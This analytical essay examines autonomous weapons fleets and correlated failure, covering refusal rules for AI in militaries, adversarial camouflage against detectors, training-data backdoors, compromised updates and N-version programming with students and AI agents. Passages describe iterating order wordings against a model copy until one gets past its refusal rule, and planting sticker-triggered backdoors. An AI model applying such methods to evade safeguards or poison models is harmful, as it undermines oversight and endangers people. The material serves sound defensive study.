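If one machine misjudged an order, every identical machine would misjudge it too. Anthropic writes that Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send Claude similar requests, and warns that errors can repeat across conversations and be harder to correct. It therefore asks Claude to prefer to raise concerns or decline rather than do anything more drastic, ideally before a task begins. Its example is a surgeon, who should turn down a doubtful operation rather than stop halfway. A fleet that wrongly judged an order unlawful in the middle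 of a battle, and stopped, could likewise leave the troops beside it defenceless along the entire front. Shulkitas has a similar worry about people, and uses the phrase "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity" to describe a force that is too quick to refuse.

A leader could also test an unlawful order on a spare copy of the software, trying one wording after another, which a general cannot do in private with his own brigade. Suppose the rule stops 95% of attempts and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. After 50 attempts, the leader has a 92% chance of finding a wording that works, and it will then work on every machine. Real wordings would not be independent, and a good rule might stop all of them, but a 95% success rate in testing would be much less reassuring than it sounds. Forethought warns that military leaders could also use AI to help write justifications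 that would get the machines to support a coup.

Many orders are also hard to classify as lawful or unlawful. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that follows when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that might violate citizens' rights. Human officers can disagree about such an order, and their disagreement delays its execution. Developers of autonomous weapons would have to choose an answer beforehand, or at least a method for reaching one.

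Forethought considers three ways for the machines to interpret a rule and finds a danger in each. If the machines follow what the rule's writers intended, the writers gain power that nobody else can see in the text. If the machines follow the judgement of a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup themselves. If the machines interpret the text on their own, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test strange and controversial cases extensively, which would reduce the number of surprises but would not settle who should decide what a rule means.

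At present, a company or the government that buys from it usually has the final say. Anthropic's document gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say over safety when those who instruct Claude disagree. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that the language of constitutions and virtue risks hiding who holds this power and who should answer for it.

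The refusal rule may not cover models used by the military. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the document containing the rule applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and that the company told *Time* that models for the American military would not necessarily have the same training. A contract set the limits on military use. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

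The company had in effect refused an order, and the government responded as commanders often do, by looking for somebody more willing. This complicates Forethought's proposal to buy from several suppliers. Having more suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to take over the fleet in secret, but it also makes it easier to replace one that insists on a refusal rule. The White House memorandum on AI calls for several vendors partly so that no supplier can cut the military off. If the law required all suppliers to follow a refusal rule, the government could not escape the rule by switching suppliers, as long as the legislature and courts were willing to defend it against the government of the day.

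### Drones that watch soldiers

Machines might also restrain people. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in Thompson's place over a future My Lai, recognising that the people below are unarmed civilians and telling the soldiers so by text message or synthetic voice. In 2025 they thought this "Thompson drone" could not be built with existing technology but was becoming more plausible, because infantry units already trained with drones and companies advertised software for distinguishing civilians from combatants.

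Probasco and Jang distinguish the drone's possible roles by how much freedom it leaves the soldiers. As a tool, it would only supply pictures or relay messages. As a coach, it would recommend a halt, which the soldiers could ignore, though less easily if it reported them to headquarters for doing so. An enforcer would threaten to shoot, as Thompson did. Probasco and Jang recommend none of these roles and say it is unclear whether an enforcer would reduce harm to civilians.

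Reporting looks the most promising. Thompson's report helped to end the killing, and a drone could send video to several headquarters and an inspector general at once, which would make a cover-up harder. The drone would not share the soldiers' anger or depend on them for its safety. But a commander who had ordered the massacre would not act on the report, so someone else would have to.

An army's drones would probably all run the same software. If that software regularly mistook a certain kind of civilian for a fighter, no drone would warn anyone, and soldiers might take the silence as permission to attack. If it mistook fighters for civilians, drones would interrupt lawful attacks across the whole army. Drones that only advise soldiers limit both dangers, because the soldiers can still check the target themselves.

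Arming the drone would remove that protection and create another risk. Probasco and Jang note signs that leaders in Russia and China might use such systems because they do not trust their junior soldiers' judgement. With only a change of instructions, a drone that can threaten soldiers for shooting civilians could threaten them for refusing to shoot. Dursi and Maples could refuse Calley's order because the other men in the platoon did not force them to obey it.

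## How an enemy uses a weakness that every unit shares

The farmers in the lorry example did not know that a load of pipe would make the machines fire. An enemy who found out could send pipe lorries past the fleet until it ran out of ammunition, or drive them through a town and film the machines firing there. With more work, the enemy might learn to cause the opposite error by painting a real launcher so that every machine classified it as a hay wagon.

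Suppose one situation in a million makes a machine fail. In ordinary use, the machine will go through a million situations, on average, before it meets one that does. But an enemy who has captured a working copy might be able to show it a thousand pictures a second, and even random guessing would then find a failure in about 17 minutes on average. Attackers can find one faster by keeping the changes to a picture that lower the machine's confidence.

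The enemy can then repeat the failing situation at will. Suppose a machine errs in a share p of ordinary encounters. In a share a of all encounters, the enemy presents a prepared deception, which works with probability s. The overall error rate is

(1 − a)p + as

If p is one in a million, a is 1% and s is 70%, the machine errs in about 0.7% of encounters, or 7,000 times its tested rate. Making p ten times smaller would barely change that 0.7%. Testers learn little about s from even a perfect record over millions of trials if they drew those trials from ordinary traffic. Scharre points out that everyone running a nuclear plant is trying to keep it safe, but weapons have to work against people who want them to fail.

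### Choosing the day

The enemy also decides when to use the weakness. Suppose a deception would defeat 50 machines in a skirmish today, or 1,000 in an offensive a year from now. Suppose also that each month the defender has a 5% chance of discovering the weakness or removing it by accident in a routine update. The deception then has a 54% chance of still working after a year (0.95¹²), so waiting would defeat 540 machines on average. A fleet's clean record in small engagements is therefore weak evidence that no enemy knows how to fool it.

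By 1942 the Royal Air Force knew that strips of metal foil, code-named Window, would fill German radar screens with false echoes. British commanders waited more than a year to use them, largely because Germany could use the same trick against British radar. When the RAF first dropped the foil, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. German gun-laying radars and the radars in night fighters used similar wavelengths, so the foil confused both. The Germans changed their fighter tactics within weeks but needed months to field enough radars on a different wavelength.

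### Deceiving sensors

An enemy can deceive a fleet without access to its software. The 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, though a human sentry would probably have noticed the box.

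A disguise that works on one machine should work on the whole fleet, but it affects only the machines that look at the disguised object. The enemy would therefore have to disguise many vehicles to protect a whole front. The defender might take a long time to notice, because a machine that overlooks a launcher produces the same record as one that passes an empty road. The main clues would be attacks by launchers that the fleet never reported, or a human observer's report that contradicts the fleet's data. The defender would probably notice sooner if a deception made machines fire at the wrong thing, because that leaves wreckage.

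Most research concerns a more systematic method, in which a computer designs a pattern that lowers a detector's confidence and someone prints it on a panel or shirt. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a single printed patch on a car's roof as a cheap and persistent way to hide the car from an aerial camera.

### Patterns that fool more than one model

The enemy may not have a copy of the fleet's model. A pattern made to fool one model "transfers" if it also fools another. If patterns transfer to the fleet's model, the enemy could practise making them on free software.

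*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes research done partly at the US Army Research Laboratory. The researchers altered cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand to match the surroundings and to lower one detector's confidence. Other detectors then missed most of the cars too. When general-purpose AI models were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle, their accuracy fell from 96% before the change to 11% after it. Some of this may be ordinary camouflage, since the cars took on the look of trees, fields or buildings. Human volunteers judged how well the cars matched their surroundings, but were not asked how easily they could find them.

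In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images from drones. A pattern made against a detector called COMO fooled it 64% of the time, but fooled two other detectors 78% and 87% of the time. Some detectors were apparently easier to fool, whichever one the researchers had designed the pattern against. As part of the attack, they also edited the infrared picture to move the car's image. An enemy painting a real car could not edit a drone's infrared picture, and without this shift a camouflaged patch fooled COMO only 44% of the time.

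*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns of angular colour blocks that resemble ordinary army camouflage. Patterns designed against one version of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, made versions 9 to 12 worse at detecting people. Repainting the same shapes in different colours removed most of the effect.

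Attacks transfer less reliably between unlike designs. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested patterned clothing on simulated pedestrians seen from above, as a surveillance camera would see them. Patterns made against YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a different structure, only 4% to 30% of the time. However, a separate comparison in the same paper gives about 77% for one such pairing, so the low range is doubtful. Patterns made against a third type of detector, D-DETR, fooled YOLO versions about 74% of the time, but the reverse worked only 16% to 62% of the time.

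An enemy can prepare for different designs by developing an attack against several at once. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a car camouflage developed against four detectors, chosen to respond as differently as possible to changes in an image. The camouflage fooled other detectors about 80% of the time in a driving simulator. Using two similar detectors worked far worse than using two different ones, and adding a fifth detector to the four barely helped.

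| Experiment | Pattern made against | Effect on other detectors | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | One detector, aerial images of cars | Detection score fell from 95–98 to 11–39 out of 100 | Projector and small printed models; confidence fell |
| Zhu and colleagues | One detector, drone images of vehicles | Success in 59–91% of cases | None reported |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | One YOLO version, images of people | Detection score fell by 18–51 points | None |
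| Huang and colleagues | One detector, pedestrians seen from above | Up to 87% success within the YOLO family | 75% success with printed clothing |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Four unlike detectors, simulated cars | 80–82% success | 71–73% success on a 1:18 model car |

Patterns usually succeed less often in physical tests than in digital ones. The success rate fell by about ten percentage points for the model car, and by about 15 for the clothing compared with a digital test on the same type of detector. Digital tests can also mislead an attacker about which method works best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that patterns on the ground around a car worked best digitally, cutting one detector's confidence by up to 86%. In the physical tests, a patch on the roof worked best because the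 camera could see it more consistently. It lowered the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of that detector, and all these experiments used publicly known models, not the ones in weapons.

Controlling exactly what a machine sees appears to be harder than hiding from it. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports an attempt to use camouflage to make a driverless car's software misjudge another vehicle's position. On detectors the researchers had not used to develop the camouflage, the largest final shift in position was 13 centimetres. An enemy may therefore be able to hide from a mixed fleet but not direct all of it onto a chosen target.

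Defenders can train their models to resist these patterns. Wang and colleagues blacked out the backgrounds of training images and put random patches on the cars. Under attack, their detector's confidence was up to 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the gains. Another kind of defensive training cut the success rate of Zhu and colleagues' attack on one detector from 78% to 52%.

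### How much of a mixed fleet one attack defeats

Suppose an army divides its fleet equally among k designs, and an attack that defeats one design has a probability t of also defeating any other. The attacked design makes up 1/k of the fleet. Each of the other k − 1 designs also makes up 1/k and fails with probability t. The expected share of the fleet lost is

[1 + (k − 1)t]/k

With four designs and t = 0.5, this is 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

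| t | Two designs | Four designs | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 82% |

The expected loss never falls below t, however many designs the army buys. The experiments do not give a single value for t, partly because they count successes picture by picture, while the formula treats each design as either defeated or safe. The lower figures for dissimilar detectors roughly match the row for 0.2, and the results for camouflage made against four detectors roughly match the row for 0.8.

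The average does not show an important benefit of variety. A successful attack on a single-design fleet defeats all of it. With four designs and t = 0.5, the attack defeats the whole fleet one time in eight if the three transfers are independent (0.5³), and at most half the time if they are not. That difference would matter greatly to an army that can hold its line with a quarter of its machines.

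The formula also applies only after the enemy has found a weakness, and more designs give the enemy more places to look. Suppose the enemy has a 30% chance of finding a usable weakness in any one design. A single-design fleet then has an expected loss of 30%. With four designs, the chance of finding at least one weakness is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the enemy uses one attack and t is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.76 × 62.5%, or about 47%. The mixed fleet has a higher expected loss than the single-design fleet unless t is below about 0.19. At a t of 0.5, however, its chance of total loss is only about 10%, compared with 30% for the single-design fleet.

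The enemy in this calculation has enough time and money to study all four designs as thoroughly as it would have studied one. If it had to divide the same effort among them, its overall chance of finding a weakness might stay near 30%, and the expected loss would then be about 19%.

### Corrupting training data and updates

An enemy who can alter the training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this with a network that read American road signs. They added training pictures that showed stop signs with a small sticker and were labelled as speed limits. The network still read ordinary signs about as well as before but mistook most stop signs with the sticker for speed limits.

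A planted weakness affects every machine that uses the trained model. It can also affect different manufacturers' designs if they were trained on the same images, which would raise t without any improvement in the enemy's methods. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the weakness, because the testers do not know which sticker to try. They would be more likely to find it if they traced where the images came from, or trained a second model on separately collected images and looked for disagreements between the two. If an army retrains its machines on footage from the front, the enemy could also plant a weakness that way, because it chooses much of what appears in that footage.

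A compromised machine may also corrupt others that share its assessments. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of AI agents assess job applicants and gave one agent biased instructions. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the biased agent. Mixing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Drones that share lists of suspected launchers could have a similar weakness, although assessing applicants is very different from identifying targets. Removing the compromised drone would not be enough if the others had already acted on its reports.

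Software updates give an enemy a more direct route. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's valid digital signature. The intruders then exploited only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which probably helped them stay hidden for months. The security company FireEye discovered the code while investigating a breach of its own network.

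A compromised update can reach every machine that accepts updates from the same source, and the enemy doesn't have to place anything in front of a camera. The update might also disable the means of stopping those machines. Scharre warns that if operators control a weapon remotely, a hacker could cause wrongful attacks and prevent the operators from taking back control. A defender might notice unexpected network traffic, or find that the update differs from a copy built independently from the same source code. Neither check would catch a change that the enemy had made to the source code itself and not yet used.

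Human forces are also vulnerable through their equipment. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers used by the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The pagers exploded almost simultaneously, killing at least 12 people and wounding more than 2,700. Any differences among the people carrying the pagers did not protect them.

### Learning what the fleet will do

An enemy can also exploit machines that are working as their designers intended. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi immobilised it. The trick worked on taxis from two companies, Waymo and Cruise, and the protesters didn't need to know anything about the software.

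Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" and gives an example from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market by exploiting how such programs behaved. A US regulator held him significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash, though researchers have pointed to several other causes. Stock exchanges responded with automatic halts in trading, but Scharre notes that nobody can impose such a halt on both sides in a war.

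Identical weapons react to the same situation in the same way, so an enemy who watches a few of them can learn how all of them will react. If they always chase the nearest target, a cheap decoy could draw many of them away at once. The machines' logs would show no fault, so the defender would have to discover the trick by noticing that the enemy kept provoking the same response. Designers can make the machines' choices less regular, but the machines' own commander would then also find them harder to predict.

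### Deceiving soldiers

Deception can work on large numbers of soldiers too. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. The commanders kept an army there for weeks after the landings. The Allies only had to fool the commanders, because the soldiers stayed where their commanders put them.

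An enemy cannot capture a copy of a human sentry and test thousands of disguises on it. But people see and misjudge things similarly enough that an army can test its camouflage on its own soldiers and expect it to work on the other side's.

Soldiers are better than autonomous weapons at changing their methods once they suspect a trick. During the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, small teams of German commandos crossed the lines in American uniforms. American sentries began to question everyone about baseball, film stars and state capitals. One sentry held up General Omar Bradley for correctly naming Springfield as the capital of Illinois, because the sentry thought it was Chicago. The questioning caused long delays, but the Germans could hardly rehearse answers when each sentry made up his own questions.

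Machines can eventually recover more completely than soldiers, since one good update protects the whole fleet, while every new soldier has to learn about a deception. But the fleet remains vulnerable until that update arrives. A soldier who finds that an enemy tank is made of rubber can warn others by radio the same afternoon, and they will know what to look for. A fleet may keep attacking rubber tanks until its designers can retrain it, unless they have given it a way to act on such a warning.

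## Whether separately built designs fail independently

An army that buys two designs instead of one gains little if both mistake a load of pipe for a rocket launcher. In engineering, design diversity means having separate developers build different designs for the same task, in the hope that the designs will not share faults. An enemy can search for a disguise that fools several designs. The designs can also fail together by accident, because people who work apart often find the same things difficult.

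### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Littlewood and colleagues explain a model of this effect that David Eckhardt, a NASA researcher, and L. D. Lee published in 1985. Suppose many teams each write a program for the same task without any contact. The difficulty of a situation x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail in it. (In the earlier calculation, θ was the unknown error rate of a single design.) The average difficulty over all situations, E(θ), is the failure rate of a typical program.

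In any one situation, the failure of one program has no influence on another, so two programs chosen at random both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all situations gives

P(both fail) = E(θ²) = [E(θ)]² + Var(θ)

If the designs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be the square of the average difficulty. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations, so it is zero if every situation is equally hard and positive otherwise.

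Suppose that 99% of situations are easy, with a probability of failure θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A typical program fails in 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, of situations. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together in 0.006², or about 0.0036%, of situations. They actually fail together in 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, of situations, which is about 70 times as often. This happens even though the teams never spoke and no program influenced another, because when one program fails, the situation is probably hard. The chance that the second program also fails therefore rises from 0.6% to 42%.

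The second program still helps, since the two fail together less than half as often as one program fails, but the improvement is far smaller than the 167-fold gain expected if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a buyer cannot claim that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together only once in a million, so someone has to test the pair.

In the model, correlation can also rise as programs get better. If developers removed every failure in the easy situations and none in the hard ones, each program would fail less often, but the two would fail together about as often as before. When one failed, the other would now have a 50% chance of failing too.

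Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller let the teams use deliberately different methods, A and B, which may find different situations hard. The chance that both programs fail is then

P(both fail) = E(θA)E(θB) + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard only for method A, another 1% are hard only for method B, and the rest are easy for both, with the same difficulties as before. Each program still fails about 0.6% of the time, but both fail together in only about 0.0011% of situations, about a third of the rate expected if they failed independently.

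Littlewood and Miller did find a negative relation in one set of experimental programs, but the case was contrived and it took 42 programs to establish. A weapons buyer has two or three designs and seldom knows beforehand which situations each company's methods will handle badly. The buyer can still require different methods, which should give a more reliable pair on average than leaving the differences to chance, provided the methods are about equally good. A very different but much worse design can fail so often that the pair is less reliable than two designs built by the better method.

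Designs that use different sensors can still fail together. A radar and a camera rarely break down for the same reason, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the software interpreting their signals will fail independently. A developer who has never thought about irrigation pipe may write software that misidentifies it in both radar and camera data.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

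In N-version programming, several programs written separately to one specification run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program, based on a problem from an anti-missile system, reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

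Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students, each of which had already passed 200 tests. They ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

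The gap is far wider for larger groups. If the programs had failed independently at their published rates, three or more would probably never have failed on the same input in the million tested. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all affected programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. One of these faults concerned checking whether three radar echoes lie in a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one echo between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if that echo is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle, but more than one student forgot to accept 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at two national laboratories,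 also made several of the same mistakes as others.

Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They concluded that certain inputs require difficult calculations, and that programmers may make mistakes at different steps of them. If an army compared two designs' source code and found no mistake in common, it would therefore have only weak evidence that the designs fail independently.

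Voting among the students' separately written programs greatly reduced failures, although the experiment has often been used as an argument against separate designs. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%. When one program failed, another chosen at random had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02, whereas identical copies given the same input would have a ρ of 1.

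Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual methods. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson replied that the Los Angeles team had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with methods close to those in Los Angeles, tested this and also rejected independence. In that study, groups of three programs that voted on the output failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

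Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They tested short programs, of a few hundred lines each, and counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs was wrong. Only one of those outputs was the decision to launch a missile, so the 1,255 joint failures do not mean 1,255 wrong launch decisions.

### The same program, written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no error in a million further tests.

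Among the rest, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even that expected count is high, because about three quarters of it comes from one very poor program that failed more than 10,000 times and was bound to fail on some of the same inputs as others by chance.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar echoes would fit inside a circle of a given size. If the echoes lie almost in a line, a circle just wide enough to span the outer two contains all three, but the circle that passes through all three can be enormous. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, so in such cases they could wrongly report that the echoes did not fit. The specification was clear about this requirement, but it was less clear about a condition on angles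 that caused some of the smaller faults.

Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent the mistake. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. An army might easily count a Pascal program from one company's agent and a Rust program from another's as two designs, even though both could contain the same circle error.

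| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the programs | Students | AI coding agents |
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

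The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to comparing people with machines. Individually, the AI-written programs failed less often than the students' programs, but votes of three students' programs failed less often than votes of three AI-written ones. The two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so the exact figures are not perfectly comparable. Still, the students' mistakes were varied enough for a vote to remove most of them, while many of the agents' mistakes were too similar for a vote to remove.

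Ron and colleagues are more positive about voting. They tried all 17,296 possible trios of programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and that 68% of trios never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, which makes the drop to 131 look much smaller.

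A trio also tended to either remove the circle mistake completely or keep it in full. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the trios that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, with a maximum of 419. Three programs chosen at random include at least two of those 18 about 31% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of trios that failed. Whether a trio failed therefore seems to have depended on whether at least two of its programs had made the same mistake. Voting reduced the share with this fault very little, from 38% of single programs to 31% of trios.

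All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so for this task, choosing the best developer would have worked better than holding a vote. The models were older than the best now in use, and newer ones may get the circle right every time. That would remove this shared fault but would not show that the remaining faults are independent.

In a larger study with more varied tasks, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models attempt 224 problems in five programming languages. On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority of five did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The choice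 of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

The researchers left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. That makes sense for studying variety, but it means the percentages do not describe programming in general. They also inspected faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. Forethought advises that rival suppliers of military machines should not all design them with the same company's AI. These results make that advice look sensible, though using different companies' AI is evidently only a partial remedy.

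### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers can't find a trained model's mistakes by reading lines of code, so they compare its answers with those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

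Among 71 models answering one set of four-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Among 349 models answering another set, where most questions had ten choices, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

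This measure fits targeting fairly well. If two machines both misidentify a lorry, one may take it for a launcher and fire while the other takes it for a hay wagon and does not. If both take it for a launcher, both fire. But the measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so 60% agreement does not mean a 60% chance that two models fail together. Random choice is also a very low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a few answers marked wrong may be right.

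Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did models with the same basic architecture (the general plan of the network), on the question set for which the researchers knew the architectures. Accuracy mattered more than company on the four-answer questions. The researchers' regression predicts agreement of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models, while belonging to the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the ten-answer questions, company and architecture matter more than a similar difference in accuracy.

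A buyer who chooses the two most accurate designs on the market may therefore get two that make similar mistakes. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, removing easy errors raises the correlation among those that remain, but two excellent designs can still fail together less often than two mediocre ones with unrelated errors. Kim and colleagues did not report their results in a form that shows whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the rise in correlation.

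They also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement that close would be hard to explain by difficult questions alone. An army with two suppliers would want to know whether one had started from the other's model, and comparing the models' errors could reveal this even if it was not stated in the contracts.

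### How much agreement is too much

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether such results show what they seem to. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is examining his own earlier evidence.

Judging whether models agree too much requires a baseline for how much agreement to expect. The usual baseline uses only each model's accuracy or treats all wrong answers as equally likely. Jo and colleagues also accounted for the difficulty of each question, using a method from educational testing that estimates it alongside each test-taker's ability. When they reanalysed the data this way, most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

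Analysts could have the same dispute about the programs in the worked example of Eckhardt and Lee's model. The programs fail together 70 times as often as expected from their failure rates alone, so an analyst who considers only those rates would report severe monoculture, while one who knows which situations are hard would report none, because the programs fail independently within each kind of situation. Knight and Leveson also used the baseline that considers only failure rates, so their result is compatible with students who worked independently and made mistakes on the same hard geometry.

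Jo and colleagues show that the adjusted baseline also has a weakness. A question's difficulty can be judged only by which models get it wrong, so the result depends on which models are included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost unrelated, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added other companies' models that could answer some of those questions. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline for theoretical reasons, checking the result against other reasonable baselines, and investigating when the answers differ. When they investigated the larger set, they found that models clustered by developer and model family, which they accept as evidence of some monoculture.

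The cause of a shared failure matters little to a commander with two designs in the field. If both fire on the same farm lorries, the farmers die whether the cause is monoculture or a hard question. The cause matters more to an official deciding whether to buy a third design. If the first two fail together because they came from the same original model, an unrelated design may well help. If lorries carrying pipes are hard for every design on the market to identify, a third design probably will not help, and the money would be better spent on photographs of those lorries.

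The estimate of difficulty also depends on who takes the test. Every network in a comparison might misidentify a load of pipe that a farmer's son would easily recognize. Software that estimates difficulty only from the networks' answers would rate the picture as hard and would not flag their agreement as unusual. Adding people to the comparison would reveal that the networks share a blind spot.

### Training models to make different mistakes

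Developers could try to prevent shared errors while they train the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically how far training can produce several models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same case. Its examples are decisions such as lending, where an applicant suffers most if every bank wrongly refuses a loan.

Training each model on separate data gives the clearest benefit. If a training method has a 10% chance of producing a model that errs on a given case, two models trained on unrelated sets of examples have a 1% chance of both erring on it. Each further model with its own data cuts the chance that all of them err by another factor of ten.

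Training several models on the same data can also help, but only with errors that come from chance events during training. Most training begins from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different answer on a doubtful case. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for stable methods, meaning those whose answer rarely changes when they are trained on a fresh set of examples with the same random numbers. If the answer to a case changes at most 1% of the time and the method gets that case wrong 10% of the time, the guarantee covers at least 90% of possible data sets. For those, five models trained on the same data from different random starts have at most a 0.24% chance of all being wrong. Training each model on a separate data set would reduce that chance to 0.001%. Methods this stable need so much data that Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to divide the data among the models.

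Training a model again from a different random start does not add examples that the data lacks. Suppose that one vehicle in 10,000 is a lorry carrying pipe and that a company trains on pictures of 10,000 vehicles chosen at random. The chance that the set contains no pipe lorry is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains none, all the models trained on it may have the same fault. Reducing the chance of having none to 1% takes about 46,000 pictures.

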